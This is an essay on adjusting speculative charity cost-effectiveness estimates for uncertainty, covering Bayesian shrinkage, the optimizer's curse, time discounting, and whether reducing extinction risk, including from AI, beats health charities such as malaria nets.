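Charities differ by multiples, so it makes sense to compare them in powers of ten, where 1 times some benchmark is 0, 10 times is 1 and 1,000 times is 3. If the prior is centred on the benchmark with a standard deviation of one power of ten, about two thirds of projects are between a tenth as good and ten times as good as the benchmark. Suppose a project is then estimated to be 1,000 times as good. If the estimate's error also has a standard deviation of one power of ten, the prior and the estimate count equally, so the result is halfway between 0 and 3, at 1.5, or about 32 times the benchmark. If the error's standard deviation is three powers of ten, the estimate gets a tenth of the weight, and the result is 0.3, or about twice the benchmark.

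These results are medians, so the true value is equally likely to be above or below them. The expected value is the mean, which is higher. If a project is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000 times as good as the benchmark, the midpoint in powers of ten is 100 times, but the mean is 505 times. The table shows the median and mean for an estimate of 1,000 times the benchmark, with spreads and errors in powers of ten.

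| Spread of prior | Error of estimate | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 32 | 119 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 22 |
| 2 | 1 | 251 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 13,000 |

In the last row, the mean is higher than the estimate itself. Before any evidence, a prior that wide has a mean of about 40,000 times the benchmark, nearly all of it from rare, enormous successes that a vague estimate does little to rule out. So the formula can greatly lower the median for a speculative cause and still leave the cause looking very good to a donor who ranks gifts by expected value.

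The formula also never moves an estimate past the prior. In the first section's calculation, research on extinction was 25,000 times as good as malaria nets. If the typical project is as good as nets, the research still ranks above nets however large the error in that figure is. The ranking reverses only if a donor believes that the typical untested project is worse than nets, which is plausible, since GiveWell picked nets for being unusually good. Suppose the typical project is a hundredth as good as nets, and the prior's spread is one power of ten. Nets then rank higher by the median of the adjusted estimate once the error in the 25,000 passes about 1.5 powers of ten, and by the mean once it passes 2.3. If the typical project is a tenth as good as nets, nets rank higher by the median once the error passes 2.1, but never by the mean.

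### Why a fixed safety margin fails

GiveWell's essay argues that the right reduction depends on how rough the estimate is, how strong the prior is, and how far apart the two are. It objects to dividing by ten or a hundred, as people often do when they suspect their estimates are too high. In the example above, the median fell by a factor of about 32 with the smaller error and about 500 with the larger one.

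An adjustment to an estimate can be far too small, as in an example Hurford took from Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise*. Moody's had raised the default risk it assumed for its safest class of securities by 50%, but defaults turned out to be about 200 times as common as the rating agencies had estimated.

A simplified security that loses money only if five mortgages all default shows how an error can get so large. Each mortgage has a 5% chance of defaulting. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is 0.05^5, or one in 3.2 million. If a fall in house prices would make all five borrowers default together, the chance is one in 20, which is 160,000 times as high. Adding a 50% margin to the first figure raises it only to about one in 2.1 million, which corrects almost none of the error.

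Estimates for speculative causes can go wrong in the same way, because they usually multiply several guesses. Suppose there are five guesses, each with an error of half a power of ten, or roughly a factor of three either way. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total error is about 1.1 powers of ten. If they all come from the same mistaken picture of the future, they add up to 2.5 powers of ten. With a prior spread of one power of ten, the estimate of 1,000 times the benchmark shrinks to a median of 22 in the first case and 2.6 in the second. Simply dividing the estimate by ten would give 100 in both cases.

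The Moody's story shows that enormous errors can happen even in a business with plenty of data, but not that they are common. An error by a factor of 100,000 could also make an estimate far too low. Large errors justify reducing an estimate only if very good projects are rare or if people tend to overestimate.

Karnofsky's most extreme case was Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people by magic if he doesn't get them. Say the stranger's claim, if true, would make paying him a million times as valuable as a good deed one spread above average. Someone who is 99.99% sure that he is lying still values paying him at 100 such deeds. Karnofsky instead assumed that the error is as large as the claim X. With a prior centred on 0 and a spread of 1, and without converting to powers of ten, the formula gives

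X / (X² + 1)

A claimed value of a million shrinks to an estimate of about one millionth. Larger threats therefore deserve less attention than smaller ones, which Karnofsky thought was right.

Thrasymachus (2014), in *Expected value estimates you can take (somewhat) literally*, found this deeply implausible as a general rule, since it means that raising the estimate for a good charity can lower its expected value. This happens only because the error is assumed to grow in step with the estimate. If the error stays at 10, an estimate of 10 shrinks to 0.10 and an estimate of 20 to 0.20, so the charity with the higher estimate still has the higher expected value. Karnofsky's assumption suits a mugger who can add zeros at will, but it applies to a research project only if the project's estimate grew in the same way.

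### The optimizer's curse

Donors compare many estimates and choose the highest, which creates a further problem that Smith and Winkler (2006) named and analysed in *The optimizer's curse*. In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a typical error of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three is on average 0.85 too high.

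For example, suppose that three charities each save 100 lives on the same budget, and that estimates of their work are typically off by 20 lives. The highest of the three estimates will be 117 on average. It will be too high unless all three estimates are too low, which happens only one time in eight. With thirty such charities, the highest estimate would average about 141. Builders call a version of this the winner's curse, because the firm that wins a contract with the lowest bid has often underestimated the cost.

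The statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that picking the option with the highest estimate may still be the right decision, even though it is a mistake to believe the estimate itself. This holds only if the estimates are about equally reliable. If ten well-studied charities each save 100 lives, with errors of 10, and ten speculative ones each save 80, with errors of 50, the best-looking well-studied charity will seem to save about 115 lives and the best-looking speculative one about 157. A donor who trusts the estimates will usually choose a speculative charity and save 20 fewer lives.

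Shrinking each estimate towards a prior before comparing them corrects for the optimizer's curse, if the prior is right. Smith and Winkler called this "disciplined skepticism". In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal gives an example where the true effects of projects have a spread of 100 lives and the estimates have an error of 50. The top project then typically looks about 25% better than it is. Shrinking gives the estimate 80% of the weight, so an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200, which removes the excess.

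The corrected simulations in Smith and Winkler's *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (2007) show that the curse is weaker when the options' true values differ a lot. Someone who believes that a few causes are thousands of times better than the rest can therefore expect less disappointment from picking the top one. But they need some knowledge of the true values to tell whether the differences are real or come from errors in the estimates.

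A donor can't escape the optimizer's curse by avoiding numbers. Coverage Critic (2019) observes that someone who compares rough impressions of several opportunities is also choosing the best-looking of many uncertain options. Relying on impressions also makes it harder to see how large the error might be.

### Disputes over the prior

BeerAdvocate gave no reason for adding ten imaginary reviews rather than one or a hundred. Karnofsky recalled that when the site lowered the number, lesser-known beers overtook the mainstream ones at the top of the list. The average score for beers is at least known, whereas nobody knows the average for charities, or even whether to average over health charities, all charities, or everything people do to help others.

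The spread of the prior is as hard to settle as its centre. One of Karnofsky's readers, David Barry, took a treatment for a parasitic disease that supposedly saved a life for $100, and assumed this put it among the best 5% of charities. If cost-effectiveness varies by a factor of 10,000 across the middle 95% of charities, the typical one saves a life for about $4,500. If it varies only by a factor of 10, the typical one does so for about $260. Barry thought GiveWell and Giving What We Can disagreed mainly about this range, with GiveWell believing it was wide and Giving What We Can believing it was narrow.

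The prior's shape matters most for the largest claims. On a bell curve, a project ten standard deviations above average is more than 10^21 times rarer than an average one, which all but rules it out in advance. Tracking asteroids might be such a project. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in 100 million years, a chance of about one in a million per century. Astronomers have ruled out an imminent one at a cost of roughly $100 million. If people could have deflected an asteroid found in time, each $10,000 lowered the chance of extinction this century by about one in ten billion. The made-up figure for AI research in the first section is the same, so it isn't absurd in itself. But the asteroid figure is based on the rate of past impacts, and AI research has no comparable record.

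Ord objected to the bell curve as well. A log-normal prior, which is a bell curve over powers of ten, allows more large successes, but he said that it doesn't quite fit health programmes either, because some do harm and others save more money than they cost. The possibility of harm is the more serious problem for speculative causes. Under a log-normal prior, every project does at least a little good, so no amount of shrinking can turn an estimate negative. A donor who thinks a grant might backfire has to account for that separately.

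### Dickens's attempt to use the method

Dickens (2016), in *On Priors*, tried to apply the method to real causes. He looked for the prior's shape in a published list of the costs of health programmes, but the list was short, covered only health, and included only programmes that had already attracted attention. He then compared two candidate priors, log-normal and Pareto. Under a Pareto prior, each doubling of an effect's size makes it rarer by the same factor. That factor grows with the size of the effect under a log-normal prior, so very large effects are far more common under the Pareto.

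The table shows his results for four causes, in multiples of the typical project. He guessed that the typical project was about as good as GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. The errors are also his guesses, in powers of ten.

| Cause | Raw estimate | Error | Log-normal, spread 0.5 | Log-normal, spread 1 | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
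| Malaria nets | 11 | 0.3 | 5.8 | 9 | 6.8 |
| Animal advocacy | 20,000 | 0.8 | 16 | 419 | 34 |
| AI safety | 10^40 | 2 | 225 | 100 million | 9 × 10^16 |

The log-normal figures are medians and the Pareto figures are means, but this explains very little of the difference. The mean for AI safety with the narrower log-normal prior is only about 420.

Dickens himself judged that a dollar spent on nets was worth about $6 to $8 in cash transfers. The narrower log-normal prior and the Pareto prior both give results close to that. They also roughly agree on animal advocacy, but their estimates for AI safety differ by a factor of more than 10^14. So a donor can't choose a prior for speculative causes by testing it on causes that people can check.

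Dickens chose the log-normal prior with a spread of 0.5 because he couldn't believe that a dollar for AI safety was worth 94 quadrillion dollars in cash transfers. He admitted that choosing a prior by its results is somewhat circular. Choosing it this way gives someone who finds the 94 quadrillion figure believable no reason to change their mind.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the essay, objected that if a prior's shape is fixed, evidence can't correct it. For example, evidence that the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years is evidence that many actions have large long-run effects. He recommended dividing one's confidence among several shapes and adjusting the shares as evidence comes in. Dickens agreed that giving even a 10% share to the Pareto prior would make the highest estimates count for much more.

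Shulman also criticised Dickens's idea of using different priors for different causes. Dickens suggested that the typical project for factory-farmed animals or future people might be ten times as good as one for the global poor, because powerful people care less about animals and future people. Shulman replied that this exempts one kind of evidence from the discount. A tenfold advantage in the prior carries over almost fully to the final estimate, whereas the same advantage in the initial estimate for a top cause shrinks to almost nothing.

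### Guessing the error

Discounting a speculative estimate also requires guessing how wrong it might be. Dickens first used errors of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 4 powers of ten for the four causes, then lowered them because he decided he had counted his doubts twice, once in the errors and once in the prior. With his preferred prior, the original errors would have put animal advocacy first at 7.2, ahead of AI safety at 4.1 and nets at 3.3. The revised errors put AI safety far ahead. Both sets are reasonable guesses, and nobody has a record of past estimates for AI safety that could show which is closer.

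Dickens soon built a fuller model, and the order changed again. Both estimates now included the distant future, and the raw estimate for AI safety was about a hundred times the one for animal advocacy. But the AI safety estimate also had a larger error, so when both had the same prior, it shrank to about half the animal advocacy estimate, 119 against 240. Dickens also found at first that persuading AI researchers to care about animals beat everything else by a factor of ten or more. He then discovered an arithmetic mistake that had inflated the raw estimate by several powers of ten, and his error ranges, which covered doubts about the inputs, had not allowed for mistakes in the spreadsheet.

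Thrasymachus tried a shortcut that replaces the prior and the error with one number, the correlation between estimates and true values. GiveWell had estimated that bed nets gain a year of healthy life for about $45, or 2,222 years for $100,000, which is about 10^3.35. Thrasymachus guessed a correlation of 0.9 and multiplied the exponent by it, which gives 10^3.01 years, or $97 per year of healthy life. A correlation of 0.8 gives $210. For an AI charity with a correlation of 0.1 to beat the $97 figure, its raw estimate would have to exceed 10^25 years of healthy life per dollar.

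These results depend on the choice of $100,000 as the unit. Multiplying the exponent by 0.9 pulls the estimate towards one healthy year per $100,000, so the method implicitly treats that as the typical project. If Thrasymachus had counted healthy years per $1,000, the nets would have come out at $61 and the AI charity would have needed only about 10^9 years per dollar. The essay does note that one needs to know the average project, but the choice of this prior has a real effect on the results.

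Karnofsky didn't recommend calculating the adjustment for real charities, because he trusted his intuitions more than the formula and thought that leaving out whatever he couldn't quantify would lose more accuracy than it gained in openness. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for him, said the formula was meant to show that literal estimates mislead, and that using it for a precise calculation would be much harder. The formula does give one practical rule, which is that independent estimates that agree reduce the error. Nine independent estimates with errors of three powers of ten are as informative as one with an error of one power of ten. If the prior spread is one power of ten, a single estimate of 1,000 times the benchmark gives a median of 2 times the benchmark, while nine such estimates give 32 times.

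### Cluster thinking

Karnofsky later relied less on a single calculation. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), he described two ways of making a decision. Sequence thinking follows one chain of reasoning, uses a best guess at each step and accepts the result. Cluster thinking weighs several perspectives on the decision by how well each would hold up if one learned more. It also limits how much any uncertain perspective can count. If an uncertain argument implies that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty, it gets no more weight than if it had implied 10 times.

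His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker halves the estimate for the vaccine charity twice, once for weak evidence and once for doubts about the organisation. She cuts the estimate for the research charity by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn, because of similar doubts, the views of experts and the poor record of such charities. These cuts divide the vaccine estimate by 4 and the research estimate by 8,000, so she still chooses the research if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high. A cluster thinker counts the calculation as one uncertain point in favour of the research. She chooses the vaccine charity because it has a more reliable estimate, a better organisation, expert support and a good record.

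Karnofsky gave several reasons to expect the second approach to produce better decisions. A long chain of reasoning can fail because of one missing or badly estimated step, and people are more likely to overlook obstacles than advantages. Good forecasting systems combine several models, and if one model gave an answer 10^10 times as large as the others, a programmer would look for a bug. Karnofsky also imagined a drunk person who has concluded that he should jump from a height. That person should distrust the whole argument, because he would be just as drunk when working out how much to discount it.

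Limiting the weight of uncertain arguments has a drawback, because some causes may really be 100,000 times as important as others. Karnofsky admitted that his approach could give one charity's better management the same weight as another charity's goal being 200 billion times as important. The result also depends on how someone divides up the perspectives. If experts favour the vaccine charity because it is well run and has a good record, a cluster thinker who counts expert opinion, management and record separately has counted one advantage three times. Without a rule for the weights, other people will find it hard to spot the mistake.

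Karnofsky used both approaches. He thought sequence thinking was better for finding new ideas and that the world needed more of it. By 2014 he was giving more weight to one argument of this kind, the case for working on global catastrophic risks, because its supporters had researched it more thoroughly than he had realised.

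## How should a discount grow with distance in time?

The formula in the previous section doesn't depend on when a benefit is supposed to arrive. If someone guesses the same error for a claim about next year and a claim about 2500, the formula discounts both claims by the same amount. That can't be right in general, because most things people do stop making a difference after a while, and a distant date leaves more time for something to interfere.

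The discount is for doubt that a benefit will arrive, not for a belief that later people matter less. Suppose a buried tank of poison is certain to leak in 2500 and kill a thousand people. If we discount later lives by 2% a year, those deaths together count for less than a tenth of one death today. They count in full if we discount only for uncertainty, because they are certain to happen.

### A yearly chance that past trends stop helping

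Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, used such a discount to judge whether donors should fund faster science, which makes people richer and healthier but may also bring engineered pandemics sooner. Clancy, a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, saw little ethical reason to give later people less weight. But he based his estimates on trends from the past century, which a nuclear war, an AI takeover or explosive economic growth could make uninformative, so he assumed a fixed chance each year that the world leaves the period in which past trends are informative. If q is the yearly chance of staying in that period, a benefit t years away gets a weight of q^t.

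Clancy assumed that faster science makes no difference to life after the break. That life therefore cancels out when he compares the futures with and without faster science, but this doesn't mean it is worthless.

The choice of rate greatly affects how much a distant benefit counts. If the yearly chance of leaving is 2%, a benefit 100 years away keeps 13% of its weight and a benefit 500 years away keeps 0.004%. At 0.2%, the rate in an earlier report by Tom Davidson that Clancy mentions, the benefit keeps 82% at 100 years and 37% at 500 years.

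The cancelling step fails for any policy that changes the chance of the break. If faster science makes extinction more likely, what comes after the break depends on the policy, and Clancy dropped the contrary assumption when he turned to extinction. His answer then depended on what the long-run future is worth and on whose forecasts one believes. With the specialists' forecasts from the 2022 tournament, faster science does net harm in one version of his model if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. The superforecasters' estimates of yearly extinction risk were 140 times lower, so the future would have to be worth far more for faster science to do net harm. This kind of discount therefore suits claims about incomes, health or diets, but a donor can't use it to give less weight to the claim that a grant prevents extinction.

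### How long a difference lasts

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) built a model that also covers extinction. In the model, an action raises by p the chance that the world is in some good state, and each year in that state is worth v more than a year outside it. Each year there is also a chance r that some event erases the action's effect.

The difference an action makes can disappear because a later event undoes it, or because the same outcome would eventually have happened anyway. If an action saved humanity from extinction, a later war might still kill everyone. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved and built its own civilisation. Similarly, if a campaign got a law passed, a later parliament might repeal it, or might have passed it without the campaign.

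Suppose that v stays the same every year, and let L be the number of years the difference lasts on average. It lasts for the first year, and with probability 1 − r it is still there in the second, when the situation is exactly as it was at the start. Therefore

L = 1 + (1 − r) × L, which gives L = 1/r

and the expected value of the action is

p × v / r

If a difference has a 1% chance of ending each year, it lasts 100 years on average, however long the future is. If the chance is 0.01%, it lasts 10,000 years on average.

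Tarsney compared two ways of spending $1 million. Health programmes that save a life for about $3,000 would gain roughly 10,000 years of healthy life. Work to prevent extinction would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by p, which he deliberately set low. He assumed that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for those thousand years, it could raise that chance by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of the hours available, so p is 2 in 100 trillion. He counted only benefits more than 1,000 years away, his threshold for the far future.

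If people stay on Earth and continue to enjoy about 6 billion years of healthy life each year, the two options are equal when

0.00000000000002 × 6,000,000,000 / r = 10,000

This makes r about 0.000000012, or one such event every 83 million years. Tarsney thought this very demanding, since another intelligent species might well evolve on Earth more often than that. Even if r were zero, preventing extinction would be worth only six times as much as the health programmes, because he assumed that Earth would become uninhabitable in about 500 million years.

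In his larger model, people begin settling other stars in about the year 3000. They travel at a tenth of the speed of light, and the average star supports 300 million people. The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time. The break-even r is about 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years. The table shows the value of preventing extinction in each model, as a multiple of the value of the health programmes.

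| Yearly chance r | One event every | Earth only | With space settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 0.0001% | 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 0.000001% | 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

With space settlement, making r ten times smaller can make the action 10,000 times as valuable, because the difference it makes then lasts into a time when far more people can benefit.

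Space settlement can determine the result even if a donor thinks it very unlikely. Suppose she gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance and, if it happens, gives a one-in-a-thousand chance that r would be as low as one in a million. That makes a one-in-a-million chance of an outcome in which preventing extinction is worth 47 million times as much as the health programmes, which alone makes it worth 47 times as much in expectation. But the chance that the future turns out this way and that her million dollars makes a difference is about 2 in 100 quintillion, and Tarsney worried that his conclusion depends on a willingness to act on such small chances.

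Much of this difficulty comes from Tarsney's low p. The first section's invented figure of one in ten billion for $10,000 is equivalent to one in 100 million for $1 million, which is 500,000 times as high as his. With that figure, work to prevent extinction does at least as well as the health programmes if r is below 0.6% a year, even counting only life on Earth. So someone who is reasonably optimistic about what a grant can do can favour this work without assuming space settlement or great persistence, though anyone who accepts Tarsney's p has to assume at least one of them.

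### Uncertainty about the rate

Tarsney suspected that r is higher for changes in values and institutions than for extinction, because people can undo such changes or make them later anyway. Suppose a campaign gets a law passed, and each year there is a 5% chance that the law is repealed or that it would have passed that year without the campaign. The campaign's effect then lasts 20 years on average and has about a 3 in 100 billion chance of lasting until 2500, so the far future adds almost nothing to the case for the campaign.

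But nobody knows r for a new law. Say it is equally likely to be 5% or 0.05%. The law's effect lasts 20 years on average at the higher rate and 2,000 at the lower, so the expected duration is 1,010 years. Averaging the rates first would give about 2.5%, and wrongly put the duration at 40 years. Even if the donor gives the lower rate only a 1% chance, the expected duration is about 40 years, twice what it would be if the rate were certainly 5%.

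For the same reason, the yearly discount should fall with distance. In the case with even odds, it starts at 2.5%, but a difference that has lasted 200 years is almost certainly the durable kind, so the discount for the next year is close to 0.05%. A donor should still discount a claim about 2500 more than a claim about 2100, but a fixed yearly rate makes the gap too large unless the donor is sure of the rate.

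### Constant risk

People who want to prevent extinction usually say that the risk is high. Toby Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that high risk makes prevention less valuable if the risk stays high.

He starts from a simple model in which every century is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value follows extinction. If r is 20%, the future after this century has an expected value of only 4v, because humanity probably won't last long. If r is 0.1%, the expected value is almost 1,000v.

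Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth this century plus the expected value of all later ones, which comes to v/r by the same reasoning that gave 1/r years above. The gain is therefore

f × r × v / r = f × v

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving it is worth half a century whether the risk is 20% or 2%, and removing it completely is worth one century.

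Cutting risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high. Suppose 10 billion people live in each century, and the first section's donor spends $10,000 to raise the chance of surviving the century by one in ten billion. Her grant saves the following numbers of lives in expectation.

| Constant risk per century | Lives saved by $10,000 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5 |
| 5% | 20 |
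| 1% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 |

The malaria nets saved four. The original figure of 100,000 lives depends on an unstated assumption that the future is as safe as one with an extinction risk of one in 100,000 per century. A donor who thinks extinction is a serious danger in every century can't use that figure, and for her the two gifts are nearly equal.

Later centuries may be worth more than this one, with larger populations living better lives. *High risk, low reward* allows for this, but the gain from reducing risk is still modest if the risk is high. If value grows in proportion to time, so that the hundredth century from now is worth 100 times as much as the present one, and each century carries a 20% risk, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half a present century. If value grows with the square of time, so that the hundredth century is worth 10,000 times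 as much, the same cut is worth 4.5 present centuries. At a risk of 0.2% per century, the figures are 50 and about 50,000. Reducing the risk in every century helps less than one might expect. If all centuries are equally valuable and the risk is 20%, cutting it by a tenth in every century is worth only five-ninths of a century.

### A risk that falls for good

The usual reply is that the risk is high now but won't stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation gains the power to destroy itself and either learns to control that power or dies. Getting humanity through such a period saves a long future, because a later catastrophe is unlikely to cut that future short.

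The table applies Thorstad's formula for this case to a risk that starts at 20% a century and eventually falls. It shows the value of a given cut in this century's risk as a multiple of what the same cut would be worth if the risk stayed at 20% for ever.

| Centuries of high risk | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 200 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 16 | 160 | 16,000 |
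| 5 | 9 | 83 | 8,200 |
| 10 | 4 | 28 | 2,700 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

The reply works only if the dangerous period is fairly short and the later risk is very low, and Thorstad considers these assumptions poorly supported. Spreading to other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes but, as Tarsney notes, much less from engineered diseases or hostile AI. Tarsney also points out that a hundred years ago hardly anyone could have imagined the dangers that worry people most today, so new technology may bring others.

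There is some weak evidence on the other side. Clancy used the specialists' answers in the 2022 tournament to calculate the yearly chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity. It rises from 0.18% before 2030 to 0.35% between 2030 and 2050, then drops to 0.05% for the rest of the century. Only 14 of the specialists worked on biosecurity. Also, 0.05% a year is still about 5% a century, though for a disaster far smaller than extinction.

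As in Tarsney's model, a small probability can greatly raise the expected value. Someone who assigns only a 1% chance to the risk falling to 0.001% after two centuries should multiply the value of preventing extinction by about 160. Thorstad's simple model is therefore decisive only for people who are nearly certain that the risk will never fall that far. Others can still assign a high expected value to preventing extinction, but most of that value will come from a scenario they consider unlikely.

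### Fading, cancelling and unnoticed options

Thorstad argues more broadly in *The scope of longtermism* that long-term effects seldom determine what is best. He identifies three conditions that make them unlikely to do so, and argues that most decisions meet these conditions.

As long-term effects get larger, their probability often falls faster than their size grows. For example, if an action's long-term effects follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance of saving more than 50 is less than one in a million, and enormous effects add practically nothing to the expected value. The result depends on the curve, as it did on the priors in the previous section, so Thorstad also looks for evidence that large effects rarely last. Economists who compared heavily and lightly bombed areas of Japan and Vietnam half a century later found no significant differences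 in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Possible exceptions include lower trust in the parts of Africa that lost the most people to the slave trade, but other researchers dispute some of these findings, and most of the events involved were also enormously important at the time.

One of Thorstad's critics objected that a city can regain its old population and still be ten years behind where it would have been. This is a fair objection to the example of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but a much weaker one to the comparison between areas, which would have shown a lasting lag if the lag was large enough.

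The second condition is that nobody can tell whether the effects will be good or bad. Rome's destruction of Carthage presumably changed the lives of everyone in Europe today, but it is still hard to say whether for better or worse. If good and bad outcomes are about equally likely, they cancel in the expected value. Thorstad expects this to be common because there is no record of forecasts over centuries, many professional forecasters refuse to make them, and the value of a future depends on many things at once, each hard to predict.

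One of his notes turns this into a discount. It amounts to the previous section's formula with the prior centred on zero, so a forecast keeps only this share of its face value:

1 / (1 + variance of the forecast's error / variance of the true effects)

Suppose the variance of the error grows in proportion to distance in time, and at 20 years equals the variance of the true effects. The table compares the resulting discount with a fixed yearly rate that also halves the weight in 20 years.

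| Years ahead | Growing error | Fixed yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 100 | 1/6 | 1/32 |
| 1,000 | 1/51 | about 1 in 10^15 |

The two discounts agree at 20 years, where there is some data. At 1,000 years they differ by a factor of 20 trillion, and there is no data. A donor may need both, because the fixed rate accounts for the chance that the difference a donation made has vanished, while the growing error accounts for the chance that the forecast was wrong from the start.

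Thorstad's third condition is that people don't notice most of their options. Perhaps a charity could change history for the better by saving the sight of seventeen particular children on exactly the right days. But a donor choosing between half a dozen charities for the blind couldn't realistically identify those children, so that option doesn't help the donor decide.

### Asteroids and AI

Thorstad grants that his argument does not apply to the Space Guard Survey, a programme funded by the United States Congress that has found about 95% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. The survey is an exception because extinction is permanent, astronomers predict orbits well, and Congress knew that it could fund such a survey.

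He was probably too generous about the cost. The survey cost $70 million. Thorstad assumes that an impact of this size happens once in 6,000 centuries and has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, and he uses a low estimate of 10^13 future people. From this he gets a cost of about $7 for each future life, but that figure leaves out the chance of an impact. Including it gives

$70 million / (10^13 × 1/6,000 × 1/1,000,000) = $42,000

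That is well above the $2,500 for malaria nets, even if people could deflect or survive every asteroid they found. With the first section's 10^15 future people, the cost falls to $420. With a constant extinction risk of 20% a century, it rises to about $8 million. (The previous section's calculation for asteroids was much more favourable, because it assumed that an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs would certainly kill everyone.)

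The figures matter because of an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum. Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, asked whether longtermists had answered Thorstad. Trammell, the critic who raised the point about Hiroshima, said they had answered Thorstad's criticisms before Thorstad wrote them. Any donor can give a dollar to a group that watches for asteroids, and Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill had argued that a dollar given this way does more than twice as much good as one given to the best short-term charity. If so, long-term effects always determine the choice of where to give, even if nearly all other long-term projects are hopeless.

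Others replied that longtermists mostly fund work on AI, so it is odd to defend their view with asteroids. Trammell answered that he was not defending work on AI. He said Thorstad's thesis was about decisions, and one good option is enough to refute it for donors. His logic seems right, but his argument needs asteroid charities to beat the best short-term charity. On the corrected figures, this depends on how many people will ever live, which Thorstad's other paper disputes. Astronomers have already found most of the large asteroids, so a further dollar probably buys less safety than the average dollar did in the past. Another commenter added that if AI is likely to end or transform civilisation within decades, asteroid detection protects a much shorter future.

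AI safety is a harder case for longtermists than asteroids. The benefit of preventing extinction would last if later risks are low, but it is hard to predict whether a grant will reduce the risk or increase it. Thorstad's example is the $30 million or more that effective altruists put into OpenAI in the hope of making the industry more careful. Many of them later decided that the company was not a strong advocate for safety, and effective altruists lost their seats on its board after a dispute in 2023. The money may have helped build the systems they feared.

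However, the possible benefits and harms must cancel almost perfectly to reverse a comparison with such large numbers. Suppose that a $10,000 grant either saves 100,000 lives or causes 100,000 deaths in expectation. It still beats the four lives saved by malaria nets if the chance that it helps is above 50.002%. If a constant risk of 20% reduces the stakes to five lives, that chance must be above 90%. The OpenAI investment suggests that few donors could honestly claim 90%, but it is just as hard to see what evidence could distinguish a 50.002% chance from a 49.998% chance.

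## What if no odds can be given?

Hurford compared speculative causes to a lottery with unstated odds and found the bet uninviting. A ticket costs $2 and may win $100. Suppose a buyer knows only that her chance of winning is between 1 in 150 and 1 in 10. At 1 in 150, a ticket returns 67 cents on average, a loss of $1.33. At 1 in 10, it returns $10 on average, a gain of $8. She breaks even at 1 in 50, which is inside the range, so she can't tell whether to expect a gain or a loss.

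She could treat the whole range evenly, but there is more than one way to do that. If she treats every probability in the range as equally likely, her average chance of winning is 5.3% and a ticket gains $3.33. If she writes the odds as "1 in N" and treats every whole number from 10 to 150 as equally likely, her average chance is just under 2% and a ticket loses 4 cents. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2016) gives a simpler example of the same problem. Someone is about to take a book from an unseen shelf. The book is either red or not red, which suggests a one-in-two chance of red, but it also has one of n possible colours, which suggests one in n.

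Many people avoid unknown odds even when they have no reason to think the odds are bad. Daniel Ellsberg devised the best-known case, which Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve describe in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?* An urn holds ten red balls and twenty that are black or white in an unknown mix. People often prefer betting on red to betting on black, which makes sense only if they expect fewer than ten black balls. But they also prefer betting on "black or white" to "red or white", which makes sense only if they expect more than ten.

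### Going with a best guess

Refusing the lottery ticket is also a gamble, because it is the better choice only if the chance of winning is below 1 in 50. Donors face the same problem, because buying malaria nets or keeping the money also has unknown long-run effects. This is the best argument for settling on one probability, however rough, and maximising expected value.

In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Lewis (2023) describes this kind of uncertainty as fragility. A donor has a best guess but expects it to change a lot if she learns more or thinks for longer. That is a good reason to do more research before giving, but a much weaker reason to ignore the guess once she has to choose.

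The main problem with this approach is that tiny chances of enormous outcomes can determine every decision. Pascal's mugger, the stranger who makes an unbelievable threat, could make a promise instead. If his victim thinks there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that he is telling the truth, he can promise a magical reward worth two quadrillion times what he asks for, and paying him has a positive expected value. If she lowers the probability, he can promise a bigger reward. She is safe only if the probability she assigns always falls at least as fast as his promises grow, which Karnofsky assumed it does.

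A calculation in *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* applies the same reasoning to extinction. If we expect 10^24 future lives, spending a year of US economic output to lower existential risk by five in a quadrillion would do as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charities.

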